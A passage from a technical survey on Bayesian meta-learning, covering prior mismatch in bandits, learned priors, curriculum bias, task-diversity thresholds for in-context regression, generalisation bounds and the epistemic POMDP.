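Their proof compares two Thompson samplers, one with each prior:

1. After the same history, the two posteriors differ by at most 2 × TV on average. One TV comes from the difference between the priors, and the other arises because the priors also imply different probabilities for the history.
2. A Thompson sampler acts on a single draw from its posterior, so the two agents' action probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do.
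3. Over H steps, the two agents' histories therefore differ by at most 2 × H × TV in total variation, which limits the chance that they ever part ways.
4. If they do part ways, the difference in reward is at most H × G. Multiplying the two limits gives the result.

No agent can lose more than H × G, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H). For 100-step episodes, the two priors must agree to within half a percentage point. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the H² factor is unavoidable in the worst case. They construct pairs of priors, with average payouts between 0 and 1 and far more arms than steps, for which the loss is about H² × TV / 2.

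The bound extends to other algorithms whose action probabilities change only slightly when the posterior changes slightly. The Bayes-optimal agent doesn't meet this condition, because in the two-arm game with 100 steps it switches from never trying B to always trying it as p passes 0.0148.

A simpler argument limits how much a Bayes-optimal agent can lose by having the wrong prior. In any task, a policy's expected regret lies between 0 and H × G, so changing the prior changes its average regret by at most TV × H × G. The agent's policy is at least as good as any other under the wrong prior. Under the true prior, its average regret may be higher by up to TV × H × G and the best policy's lower by up to the same amount, so the agent loses at most 2 × TV × H × G. This limit grows with H instead of H², so in the worst case the Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive to its prior than a Thompson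 sampler. However, the Thompson sampler does better with a pessimistic prior in the two-arm game.

Both limits apply to the average over tasks from the true prior, so the agent can still do badly on a particular rare task. This matters less over very long episodes, where Simchowitz and colleagues note that a "grain of truth", a tiny prior weight on the true task, is enough for Bayesian algorithms to approach the best policy. But they point out that many real problems are short. A news website, for example, may get only a few chances to recommend an article before the reader leaves.

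A better prior also can't make up for an algorithm that doesn't look ahead. One of their experiments had 20 arms, 16 possible tasks and episodes of 10 steps. Four arms quickly identified the task but never gave high rewards. Thompson sampling never played them, even with the correct prior, because they were not the best arms in any task. An algorithm called *knowledge gradient*, which chooses actions by how much they would improve the next decision, started with one of these four arms even when its prior was wrong. With the correct prior, it did much better than every version of Thompson sampling.

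### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

An agent that meets many tasks in turn can estimate the prior as it goes. Simchowitz and colleagues analyse agents that explore during their first tasks, estimate the prior from the results, and then use the estimate in a Bayesian algorithm. When rewards are 0 or 1, these agents need to play an arm at least twice within a task, because single plays reveal only its average reward across tasks. Suppose every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in one world, while in a second world, half the arms do so with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. A single play gives a 1 half the time in both worlds, but two plays of the same arm both give a 1 25 per cent of the time in the first world and 34 per cent in the second.

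In the two worked cases, the number of tasks needed to estimate the prior to within a distance ε grows as 1/ε². The bound on the loss grows as H², where H is the episode length. Keeping the same bound when the episode length doubles therefore requires an estimate four times as accurate, which takes 16 times as many tasks.

Performance also depends on which features of the prior the agent learns. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on six arms in two groups of three, where arms in the same group tended to have similar payouts. An agent that learned the averages and the correlations from 5,000 exploratory tasks performed about as well as one that knew the true prior, while an agent that learned only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward.

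Earlier methods, such as Meta-Thompson Sampling (Kveton and colleagues, 2021), learned priors for slot-machine problems. Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, extend the idea to tasks with many states, where an action also affects what the agent can do next. They assume that the long-run value of each action is a weighted sum of known features, and that every task draws its weights from the same Gaussian prior. Their agent begins with a method that needs no learned prior. It then averages the weights it estimated in earlier tasks and uses that average as the prior mean for the next task.

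A second version of the algorithm also learns the spread of the weights (their covariance) and then widens its estimate. Zhou and colleagues adopted this *prior widening* from work on pricing by Bastani and colleagues (2022). An estimate that is too narrow could make good actions look so unlikely that the agent rarely tests them, and widening protects against this.

They measure *meta-regret*, which is how much less reward the agent earns than one running the same method with the true prior. With a known covariance, their bound on the total over K tasks grows with √K, so the bound per task shrinks as the agent meets more tasks. Learning the covariance is much harder. If a task consists of N episodes of H steps, the guarantee becomes better than the one for a method without a learned prior after roughly H² tasks when the covariance is known, but only after N² × H² when it isn't. With 100 episodes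 of 10 steps per task, that is about 100 tasks compared with a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theory may overstate how many tasks are needed, because in their simulations of a recommendation system both versions came close to the agent with the true prior after brief exploration.

Explicitly Bayesian methods have Bayes' rule and the form of the prior built in. In memory-based meta-learning, the prior is learned from the training tasks and stored in the network's weights, so anything that changes the mix of training tasks changes the prior.

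### How a curriculum changes the prior

A *curriculum* is a training schedule that selects tasks according to how much the agent can learn from them. It can speed up training, but it also changes how often each task comes up. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car that can't see ice on the road. If a curriculum contains many icy roads because they are difficult, the car learns that ice is common and drives too slowly in good weather.

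Changing the task prior does no harm when the agent's history already identifies the task, because the posterior probability of the true task is then 1 under any prior that gives it some weight. A curriculum can therefore safely vary anything the agent can see, such as the layout of a building. Changing the prior causes trouble when the agent has to act while something relevant is still hidden.

Jiang and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3 points and a correct banana earns 10. The apple is correct in 70 per cent of tasks, so always choosing it earns 2.1 points on average and always choosing the banana earns 3. If a curriculum made the apple correct in 80 per cent of training tasks, the apple would earn an average of 2.4 points in training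 and the banana only 2, so the agent would learn the wrong choice.

A curriculum that replays the tasks with the highest estimated regret kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its agents did worst. Agents trained on randomly drawn tasks levelled off at about 1 point because they struggled to learn how to cross the rooms. The best agents came from a curriculum that controlled only the number of rooms, so each fruit was still correct at its true frequency.

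This solution gives up control over the hidden feature, which is a drawback if the agent needs practice with rare conditions. Jiang and colleagues' alternative, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each training step, a second simulator copies the car's position and speed and redraws the ice from the posterior based on the true ice frequency and the agent's observations so far. The agent learns from what its action does in this second simulator. It therefore practises in situations that icy roads produce, while its expectations about ice match the real frequency.

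In their driving experiment, about 6 per cent of the road was icy on average. They tested each method on Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks:

| Training method | Score at the true ice frequency | Score with 40 per cent ice | Score with 60 per cent ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 581 | 95 | −76 |
| Ordinary curriculum | 543 | 43 | −115 |
| Curriculum with ice at its true frequency | 618 | 75 | −79 |
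| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 | −1 |

SAMPLR did better on very icy tracks without losing performance under normal conditions. The ordinary curriculum unexpectedly showed the agent less ice than random sampling did, so a curriculum does not always make training harder. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the curriculum reduced ice because ice-free tracks allow higher scores and therefore higher regret, which it selects for. SAMPLR avoids the problem only if the designer knows or can estimate the true frequencies and has a simulator that can be reset to any state.

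### Training towards a universal prior

In all of these examples, somebody chose the set of tasks. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, instead covers every sequence that a computer program can generate. A program of length L bits gets a prior weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations are more likely. By the bound from prior weight, the ideal predictor loses at most about K bits in total on a source whose shortest program has K bits. This predictor cannot be computed, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them.

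In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate this predictor by meta-learning. They trained networks to predict the outputs of random programs in a simple language with seven instructions, stopping each program after 1,000 steps and keeping at most 256 symbols of output. They also proved that the experimenter can make interesting programs more common without losing universality, as long as every program keeps a non-zero probability and some mild technical conditions hold. In their language, this raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold.

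The networks learned to predict the programs' outputs fairly accurately, and larger networks did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues could not compare them with the exact Solomonoff predictor, so they used the programs that had generated the data to calculate an upper limit on that predictor's loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but the limit is loose. The outputs of longer programs were harder to predict, which is consistent with the theory.

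The networks did less well on other kinds of data. Transformers trained on program outputs were slightly more accurate than uniform guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs transferred best to sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee universality, and that random programs may rarely produce the tasks people care about. For example, a program could print the works of Shakespeare, but random sampling would almost never produce it.

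Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on 64 million sequences, or about 2^26. A program with a probability far below 2^−26 would probably not appear even once, although it is in the support. Li and Teng's later analysis suggests that this is a serious limitation. For a source whose shortest program is K bits long, the error of a nearly Bayesian network can be of the order of K + η × 2^K. With K = 26 and η = 0.001 bits, the second term is about 67,000 bits. Guessing uniformly over 256 symbols from their 17-symbol alphabet would give a loss of only about 1,050 bits, so the guarantee is useless for such a source.

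*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal version of this training as learning a prior over universal priors, but notes that this ideal is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction. It also cites Sterkenburg's conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties.

Grau-Moya and colleagues propose mixing program outputs with existing datasets, and Li and Teng's theory gives this some support. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from a chosen family of tasks, the extra loss on that family, relative to the best predictor for it alone, is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ. When λ is 0.1, this bound is 3.3 bits plus 10η. For the tasks in the other 90 per cent, it is 0.15 bits plus 1.1η. The comparison assumes that the network gets equally close to the Bayesian solution on the mixed data, which may be harder to learn.

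## How many training tasks does it take to solve new ones from the same source?

Training can leave out tasks that the source could produce, as it did with most of the programs that Grau-Moya and colleagues could have sampled. This also happens when an experimenter draws a limited pool of tasks once and reuses it throughout training. The solution that minimises the training loss then has a prior that gives no weight to tasks outside the pool, even those from the same source.

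Suppose a source can produce coins of any bias between 0 and 1, and the training pool holds ten coins with biases of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the ideal predictor for this pool is tested on a new coin with bias 0.437, it ends up predicting as if the bias were 0.45. The error is small because every possible bias is within 0.05 of one in the pool. But if each task depended on eight numbers instead of one, the same spacing would take 100 million tasks. With any smaller pool, a network that minimised its training loss perfectly should do badly on many new tasks.

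Yet trained networks often do well on new tasks. In the secret-code experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, a forecaster whose prior covered only the 100,000 training codes would usually recognise one of them after five pairs and be certain of the remaining pairs. The trained network instead spread its probability evenly over the unused outputs, which is the right forecast for codes in general.

### Regression with a fixed pool of tasks

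In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how performance on new tasks depends on the number of training tasks. Each task is a vector w of eight numbers, and each input x is another. The output is y = w·x plus random noise with a variance of 0.25, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. A transformer reads up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output from the examples before it. The loss is the squared error.

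Before training, the researchers drew M task vectors from a standard normal distribution. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, chosen at random, with new inputs and noise. The researchers then tested the network on the M training tasks and on new vectors from the same normal distribution. The new vectors are strictly out-of-distribution tasks, because they had zero probability of appearing in training, but they come from the same source as the training vectors.

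Under squared error, the best prediction is ŵ·x, where ŵ is the posterior mean of w. With a prior on the pool, this is a weighted average of the training tasks:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / (2σ²))

Here σ² is the noise variance, j runs over the examples so far, and the weights p_i add up to 1. With the normal distribution itself as the prior, the posterior mean is

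ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs so far, one per row, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is *ridge regression*, a least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero.

For example, suppose the tasks are one-dimensional, the pool contains only w = −1 and w = 0.5, the new task has w = 1, and the first example is x = 1, y = 1. The weighted average gives ŵ = 0.50, because the example fits 0.5 far better than −1. Ridge regression gives 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. With more examples, ridge regression approaches the true value of 1, but the weighted average stays at 0.50.

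With up to about 2^6 = 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of the weighted average. It did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to do better than the weighted average on new tasks but had a higher loss on the training tasks. Its error on new tasks eventually came close to that of ridge regression.

This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located the *task diversity threshold* by doubling and then quadrupling the number of sequences in each training step without adding any tasks. With smaller pools, the extra data moved the network towards the weighted average. Once the pool passed a size between 2^14 (16,384) and 2^15 (32,768) tasks, the extra data moved the network towards ridge regression instead, even though the weighted average has the lowest training loss. Doubling the number of training steps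 gave the same threshold. The researchers infer that the gradual change would become a sharp switch if the number of sequences per task were unlimited.

The pool was still sparse with 32,768 training vectors. By a rough calculation, the nearest one to a typical new vector is about 0.9 away, while a typical vector has a length of 2.8. The weighted average was therefore still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues also tested the transformer on vectors midway between two training vectors. With 32 training tasks, it did no better on these than the weighted average, but with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

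The researchers also tested whether the transformer simply had a blurred memory of its training tasks. They compared it with a predictor whose prior replaced each training vector with a small Gaussian cloud around it, and chose the width of the clouds to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed predictor from 2^13 training tasks onwards.

### What moves the threshold

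The number of tasks needed depends on the problem and on the network:

| Network | Numbers per task | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64 | 8 | between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks |
| 8 layers, width 128 | 8 | between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 8 | 2^14 tasks |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 16 | 2^15 tasks |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 32 | 2^16 tasks |

In the last three rows, the threshold doubles when the number of dimensions doubles. It therefore grows much more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the space at a fixed spacing, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, this trend is based on only three values of the dimension, and the thresholds are rounded to a power of two.

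Making the smallest network deeper or wider raised its threshold, perhaps because a larger network can store more training tasks. The usual formula for this architecture gives about 1.6 million weights for the 8-layer network and about 0.2 million for the 4-layer one, and their thresholds also differ eightfold. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because widening the 8-layer network did not change its threshold.

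*Weight decay*, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold. It also made the predictions less accurate, so a lower threshold is not always an improvement. Raventós and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has a similar effect through some implicit regularisation, without an explicit penalty.

The threshold stayed where it was when the researchers trained the 4-layer network for 2 million steps instead of 500,000. With smaller pools of training tasks, the network first became more like ridge regression and then less so. This turning point came later as the pool grew, roughly in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks in the pool, so four times as many tasks delayed it by a factor of about 1.9. With more than 2^10 tasks, this pattern no longer held, and the network was still getting closer to ridge regression when training ended.

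More data can therefore help or harm performance on new tasks, depending on how many tasks the data come from. These numbers are hard to apply to language models because researchers have not agreed on how to count the tasks in a body of text.

### The dispute over "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian solution for the training distribution. Yet ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian is more useful than asking whether it is.

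Much of this dispute is about terminology. Both groups agree that the network's effective prior can differ from its task prior. The theorem that training favours the task prior still holds, since the weighted average has a lower training loss, but training did not reach that average. In Genewein and colleagues' terms, either realisability or convergence failed.

The match with ridge regression is informative because the researchers fixed the source distribution before training. Many sensible predictors could be described as Bayesian if one had enough freedom to choose the prior afterwards. The researchers also repeated the experiment with task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian. The threshold again lay between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, and above it more data improved performance on new tasks. Neither the Bayesian nor the meta-learning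 label explains why a network that has seen only samples from a source should end up with that source's prior.

### A trade between fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues offer an explanation based on *rational analysis*, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best adaptation to an environment under limited resources. They compare a trained transformer with two ideal predictors. The *memorising predictor* has a prior over only the training tasks, while the *generalising predictor* uses the source distribution as its prior. In regression, the first is the weighted average and the second is ridge regression.

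They trained transformers in three settings, with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks:

- **Balls and urns.** The network sees balls drawn with replacement from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. The memorising predictor works out which training urns best fit the draws. The generalising predictor counts each type and adds 1 to every count, as in the formula for a coin with a uniformly distributed bias.
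- **Linear regression.** The task has the same form as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues.
- **Classification.** The network sees noisy items with labels, then has to label another noisy version of one of them. The memorising predictor recalls the label from training, while the generalising predictor copies it from the most similar item in the sequence.

In all three, larger pools of training tasks moved the network from the memorising predictor towards the generalising one. For pools of intermediate size, training for longer moved it back towards the memorising predictor.

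Their explanation treats training itself as Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constant γ sets how strongly the data count, and α reflects the diminishing returns of further training. The network's forecast is an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds.

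Suppose ΔK is 10. When the first term is 4, the log odds are −6 and the memorising predictor gets a weight of about 0.002. Its weight rises to 0.5 when the first term reaches 10 and to about 0.998 at 16. The network therefore starts with the simpler predictor and switches to the better-fitting one once the evidence for it outweighs the penalty.

A larger pool delays this switch. It increases ΔK because the memorising predictor has to store more tasks, and it usually reduces ΔL because a denser pool is more like the source, so storing its tasks helps less. Under the formula, the switch happens at N = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK/ΔL would quadruple N. If ΔL were almost zero, the switch might never happen in practice.

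Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code together with any stored tasks and taking the size of the smallest file. Another constant, β, sets how steeply the penalty rises with this size. Each grid of results covered 11 pool sizes at many points in training. They fitted only α, β and γ to each grid and held back a fifth of it for testing. Across 72 grids, the fitted formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the network's regression predictions. Its average agreement with the network was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn setting.

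This is an impressive fit for three constants, but the researchers chose the two candidate predictors in advance, and the formula applies only after an initial stage of training in which neither predictor describes the network well. They fitted it to the network's predictions on training tasks, not on new ones. In three of the classification grids, they had to multiply the estimated code size of the generalising predictor by five to get a good match, so compressed file size is evidently an imperfect measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn.

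The account fits what Raventós and colleagues found about network size. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the middle layer of each transformer block, the networks memorised more and the fitted complexity penalty shrank. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite two other 2025 papers, by Carroll and colleagues and by Elmoznino and colleagues, which reached a similar trade-off between loss and complexity from different theoretical starting points.

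### Generalisation that fades with training

If the training loss eventually outweighs the complexity penalty, an agent can lose its earlier ability to solve new tasks, which is called *transient generalisation*. Wurgaft and colleagues trace the observation to work on in-context classification by Chan and colleagues (2022) and Singh and colleagues (2023), and they reproduced it in all three of their settings. With 64 regression tasks, 256 urns or 512 labelled items, performance on new tasks first improved and then got worse within 100,000 training steps. The decline doesn't show up in the training loss, which improves as the network memorises. To detect it, an experimenter would have to set some tasks aside and test the network on them during training.

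Researchers disagree about whether generalisation also fades above the task diversity threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above it only became more like ridge regression as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute this with regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks. These networks moved closer to ridge regression throughout training, but approached the memorising predictor faster. For example, if a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 10 to 9 while its distance from the memorising predictor falls from 20 to 12, it has moved towards both but is relatively more like the memorising predictor than before.

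The result therefore weakens the claim that networks above the threshold will keep generalising forever, but it does not contradict the measurements behind that claim. It also comes from different conditions, with pools far smaller than 16,384 tasks, different networks, and a noise variance of about 0.03 instead of 0.25. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the distance from ridge regression to eventually start growing again for every pool size they examined, though they say this might take very long training.

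They studied the switch further in the urn setting, training on 512 urns for 10 million steps. As the formula predicts, the time to the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of urns. For the two largest pools, the switch came even later than predicted. Some networks also stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they reached it. Gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, sometimes helped them continue, but small changes to the training schedule could remove the effect. This failure to finish memorising is an advantage for an experimenter who wants networks to perform well on new tasks.

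### Guarantees for learned features

These experiments measure thresholds for particular networks and cannot show in advance how many tasks another problem will need. Statistical learning theory instead offers guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of training tasks, the learner will do nearly as well on new tasks from the same source as on the training tasks.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) studies a learner that looks for a *hypothesis space*, a set of possible solutions, that contains good solutions to most tasks from the source. In one application, the learner chooses neural-network features shared by all tasks, then learns each task from them. The features must be good for new tasks as well as the training tasks.

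Let b measure the complexity of the feature sets the learner can choose from, and let a be the order of the number of examples it would need for one task if it already had the right features. Baxter proves that the number of training tasks required is at most of the order of b, and that with n training tasks the number of examples required from each is at most of the order of

a + b/n

The examples needed to find the features are spread across the tasks, so each of n tasks needs about a + b/n examples, leaving out constants. Suppose that a is 20 and b is 10,000. A learner with 100 tasks needs about 120 examples of each, while a learner with 10,000 tasks needs only 21, although the total number of examples rises from 12,000 to 210,000. The learner also needs about 10,000 tasks to be confident that the features will suit new tasks.

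Baxter's bound is a worst-case limit, and b can be very large for a modern network. If the number of weights is a rough guide to b, a network with 1.6 million weights would need on the order of a million tasks. The regression experiments used a different kind of learner, but they suggest that far fewer tasks can be enough. Baxter also cites an experiment in which he and Bartlett learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 new ones.

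### Guarantees for agents that act

An acting agent must choose an action after every possible history, which gives it many more ways to overfit its training tasks. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) studies an agent that can practise without limit on N sampled tasks. It measures the agent's regret on new tasks relative to the Bayes-optimal policy for the source. The agent incurs costs instead of receiving rewards, at most c per step, so its regret over T steps is at most c × T.

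A simple guarantee comes from counting policies. If there are S states, A actions and C possible costs, there are about (S × A × C)^T histories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that does best on the training tasks has a regret of at most

c × T × √(2 × log(2 × P / δ) / N)

where P, the number of deterministic policies, is about A raised to the number of histories. The number of tasks needed therefore grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For two slot machines that either cost 1 or cost nothing, and episodes of ten plays, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only when N exceeds about 1.5 million. For 100 plays, it takes about 10^60 tasks. Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 pairs of machines with 100 plays each, so the bound was useless for an experiment that worked.

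For some problems, however, the number of training tasks needed must grow exponentially. Tamar and colleagues construct 2^T tasks, each with its own binary code. The states the agent passes through usually spell out the code, and the right action at the last step depends on which task it is. If all tasks are equally likely, 2^T random draws leave out about 37 per cent of them. The best policy for the training tasks has no basis for choosing the final action in a missing task, because the other tasks give no information about it. Regression differs because every task has the same linear form.

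To get better guarantees, Tamar and colleagues add a penalty, with strength λ, that is smallest when the policy gives every action the same probability. The penalty makes training *stable*, meaning that removing any one training task changes the policy only slightly. A policy that does not depend heavily on any single training task should also do similarly well on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most

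2λT + 2κ/(λN) + (4κ/λ + 3cT) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)), where κ = 2 × D² × c² × T² × A

The first term comes from the penalty, and the others shrink as N grows. D limits how many times more likely any history can be in one task than in another under the same policy. D may be small if the tasks differ only in a few rarely visited states. But if each step can be twice as likely in one task as in another, D can reach 2^T. Over 20 steps, D can reach about a million and D² about a trillion.

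When the source contains only finitely many tasks, D drops out. If P_min is the probability of the rarest task, the regret is at most

2λT + √(c²T² / (2Nδ) + 48c³T³A / (2δλN × P_min))

ignoring terms that shrink exponentially with N. This no longer grows exponentially with T, but it's still far from informative at ordinary sizes. Take 100 equally likely tasks, ten steps, two actions, costs of at most 1 and δ = 0.1. Even with the best choice of λ, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 6.5 million draws. Yet 1,000 draws would almost certainly include all 100 tasks. Tamar and colleagues compare their bound with the simple one at λ = 1, but there the first term alone is 2T, which is no better than the trivial limit unless the cost per step can exceed 2.

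The guarantees also don't account for learning during the new task, which many agents can do. An agent that gets several attempts at a task can try an action in the first attempt, see the result, and do better in the next. Tamar and colleagues note that general-purpose learning algorithms can do this in any task without relying on the training sample, and they leave finding a form of regularisation that encourages such exploration as an open problem. An agent that has learned every training task perfectly may not explore in a new one, because it never needed to in training.

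### Estimating the source from its tasks

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, regularise the task distribution instead of the policy. They describe each task by d numbers, such as the coordinates of a goal, and centre a narrow Gaussian on each training task. The average of these Gaussians is a *kernel density estimate* of the source. The agent then trains on new tasks drawn from this estimate, so it can encounter goals that lie between the original training goals.

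The width of the clouds matters. Narrow clouds leave gaps between the training tasks, while wide ones blur real features of the source. With the best width, N training tasks and probability at least 1 − 1/N, the regret is at most

2 × c × T × V × C_d × (log N / N)^(α/(2α + d))

V is the volume of the space of possible tasks, C_d is a constant that depends on the dimension d and the source, and α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for smoother sources. The bound grows only in proportion to T, which is a large improvement for long episodes, but the number of tasks it requires grows exponentially with d. If α is 1, halving the bound takes roughly 8 times as many tasks when d is 1 and about 1,000 times as many when d is 8, ignoring logarithms.

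The dimension is very large if every transition and cost probability can vary freely. By Rimon and colleagues' count, a task with only five states, two actions and two possible costs already takes 70 numbers to describe. Many families of tasks are much simpler. In one of their examples, an agent moves in a plane and must find a goal on a semicircle. One number describes the task, even though the agent can occupy infinitely many positions. When the tasks from a source lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, Rimon and colleagues first reduce the dimension with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the tasks vary most. The exponential growth then depends on the smaller dimension.

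The bound is loose even in one dimension. If each task is described by one number between 0 and 1, and the source is as smooth as the assumptions allow, the bound calculated with the paper's constants falls below the largest possible regret only after about 12 million training tasks. The bound is useful mainly for showing that the number of tasks an agent needs should depend on the dimension of the task distribution rather than the number of states.

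The method is more practical than its guarantee. Rimon and colleagues added it to VariBAD by estimating the density of the task descriptions that VariBAD learns and training the policy on tasks sampled from that estimate. They report better performance on tasks outside the training pool. The regression results suggest that the method could be improved. The smoothed predictor that Raventós and colleagues tested used the same kind of prior, a Gaussian around each training task, and the transformer beat it without explicitly estimating the source.

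## Why can a policy that is optimal on every training task be wrong for new ones?

An agent that has mastered a limited set of training tasks still can't be sure how a new task works. The policy that earns the most reward in training doesn't account for this uncertainty, because the agent has none about the training tasks. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that such a policy can be a poor choice for new tasks, even when they come from the same distribution.

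### The robotic zookeeper

One example from the literature is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in every zoo. It can also read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. After enough practice in a fixed set of training zoos, the robot reads every training map correctly. The map then works every time, so training favours it over the windows.

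In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads only 80 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although that was the worse strategy in every training zoo. Its map reading should improve with more training zoos, and once it reads more than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, the map becomes the better choice in new zoos too.

With the coins and slot machines, the agent had to infer its task from results, but here the map identifies the zoo from the start. Ghosh and colleagues call this visible description of a task a *context*. The robot still lacks a rule that turns any map into a location. Many rules give the same locations on all the training maps but different locations on new ones, so the robot can't be certain where the otters are in a new zoo, even though the map contains that information.

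### The epistemic POMDP

A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues use one to describe the uncertainty that remains after training, and call it the *epistemic POMDP*. Let D stand for everything the agent experienced in training. Let M stand for a complete environment, which determines what happens in every context, including those the agent has never seen. A prior P(M) and the training experience give a posterior P(M | D). Each episode of the epistemic POMDP then works as follows:

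1. Draw an environment M from the posterior, without telling the agent which one.
2. Let the agent act in M until the episode ends. It sees the ordinary state, including the context.

The expected return of a policy π in this problem is

J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) × J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is its expected return in environment M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that J(π) equals the policy's expected return at test time, provided the true environment is itself a draw from the prior. The proof takes only a line. If the true environment came from P(M), then after the agent has experienced D, its probability distribution is P(M | D), which is the distribution that J(π) averages over. The policy with the highest J(π) is therefore Bayes-optimal for new contexts.

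The epistemic POMDP is a Bayes-adaptive problem in which M is the hidden task and the agent's starting belief already includes the evidence from training. Suppose the robot assigns a combined posterior probability of 0.8 to the environments in which its map reading is right. Using the map then succeeds with probability 0.8 and using the windows with probability 0.95, so the windows are the better choice.

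### Guessing more than once

The difference between the two objectives is larger when the agent can learn from its mistakes. Suppose an agent has to name what is in a picture. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and the episode ends after a correct guess or ten guesses. On the training pictures, the agent's classifier is always right. On a new picture, it assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three labels, and we assume these probabilities are correct.

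An agent that repeats its top guess is wrong with probability 0.4 and then loses all 10 points, so it loses 4 points on average. An agent that tries the labels in order of probability makes no mistakes with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.1. Each mistake loses one point, so this agent loses 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 points on average.

| Strategy on the new picture | Average cost with one guess | Average cost with up to ten guesses |
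|---|---|---|
| Repeat the top label | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Choose among the three labels at random | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Choose at random, in proportion to the square root of each probability | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Try the labels in order | 0.40 | 0.5 |

With a single guess, as in ordinary image classification, the agent should choose the top label and doesn't need to plan for a wrong answer. With ten guesses, even choosing at random incurs half the penalty of repeating the top label. Ghosh and colleagues show that the Bayes-optimal strategy is to try the labels in order, from most to least likely. The square-root rule is best for an agent with no memory and unlimited guesses.

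The agent can't learn from training to prefer the fourth strategy to the first, because the top label is always right on the training pictures and neither strategy is penalised. Standard algorithms tend to find the first, because every fully observed MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In a blog post about the paper, Ghosh (2021) describes the same failure in mazes that the agent sees from above. If the agent walks into a wall, the view doesn't change, so the policy chooses the same move again and the agent stays stuck.

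Ghosh and colleagues tested the guessing game on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing with ten labels. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run value of each action, on 10,000 pictures and allowed up to 20 guesses per picture. They then compared it with two alternatives. One used the DQN for its first guess and guessed at random after a mistake. The other used a separately trained classifier and tried the labels in order. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN did worst on new ones. A lack of exploration can't explain this result, because the researchers gave the DQN the outcome of every label for every training picture before training.

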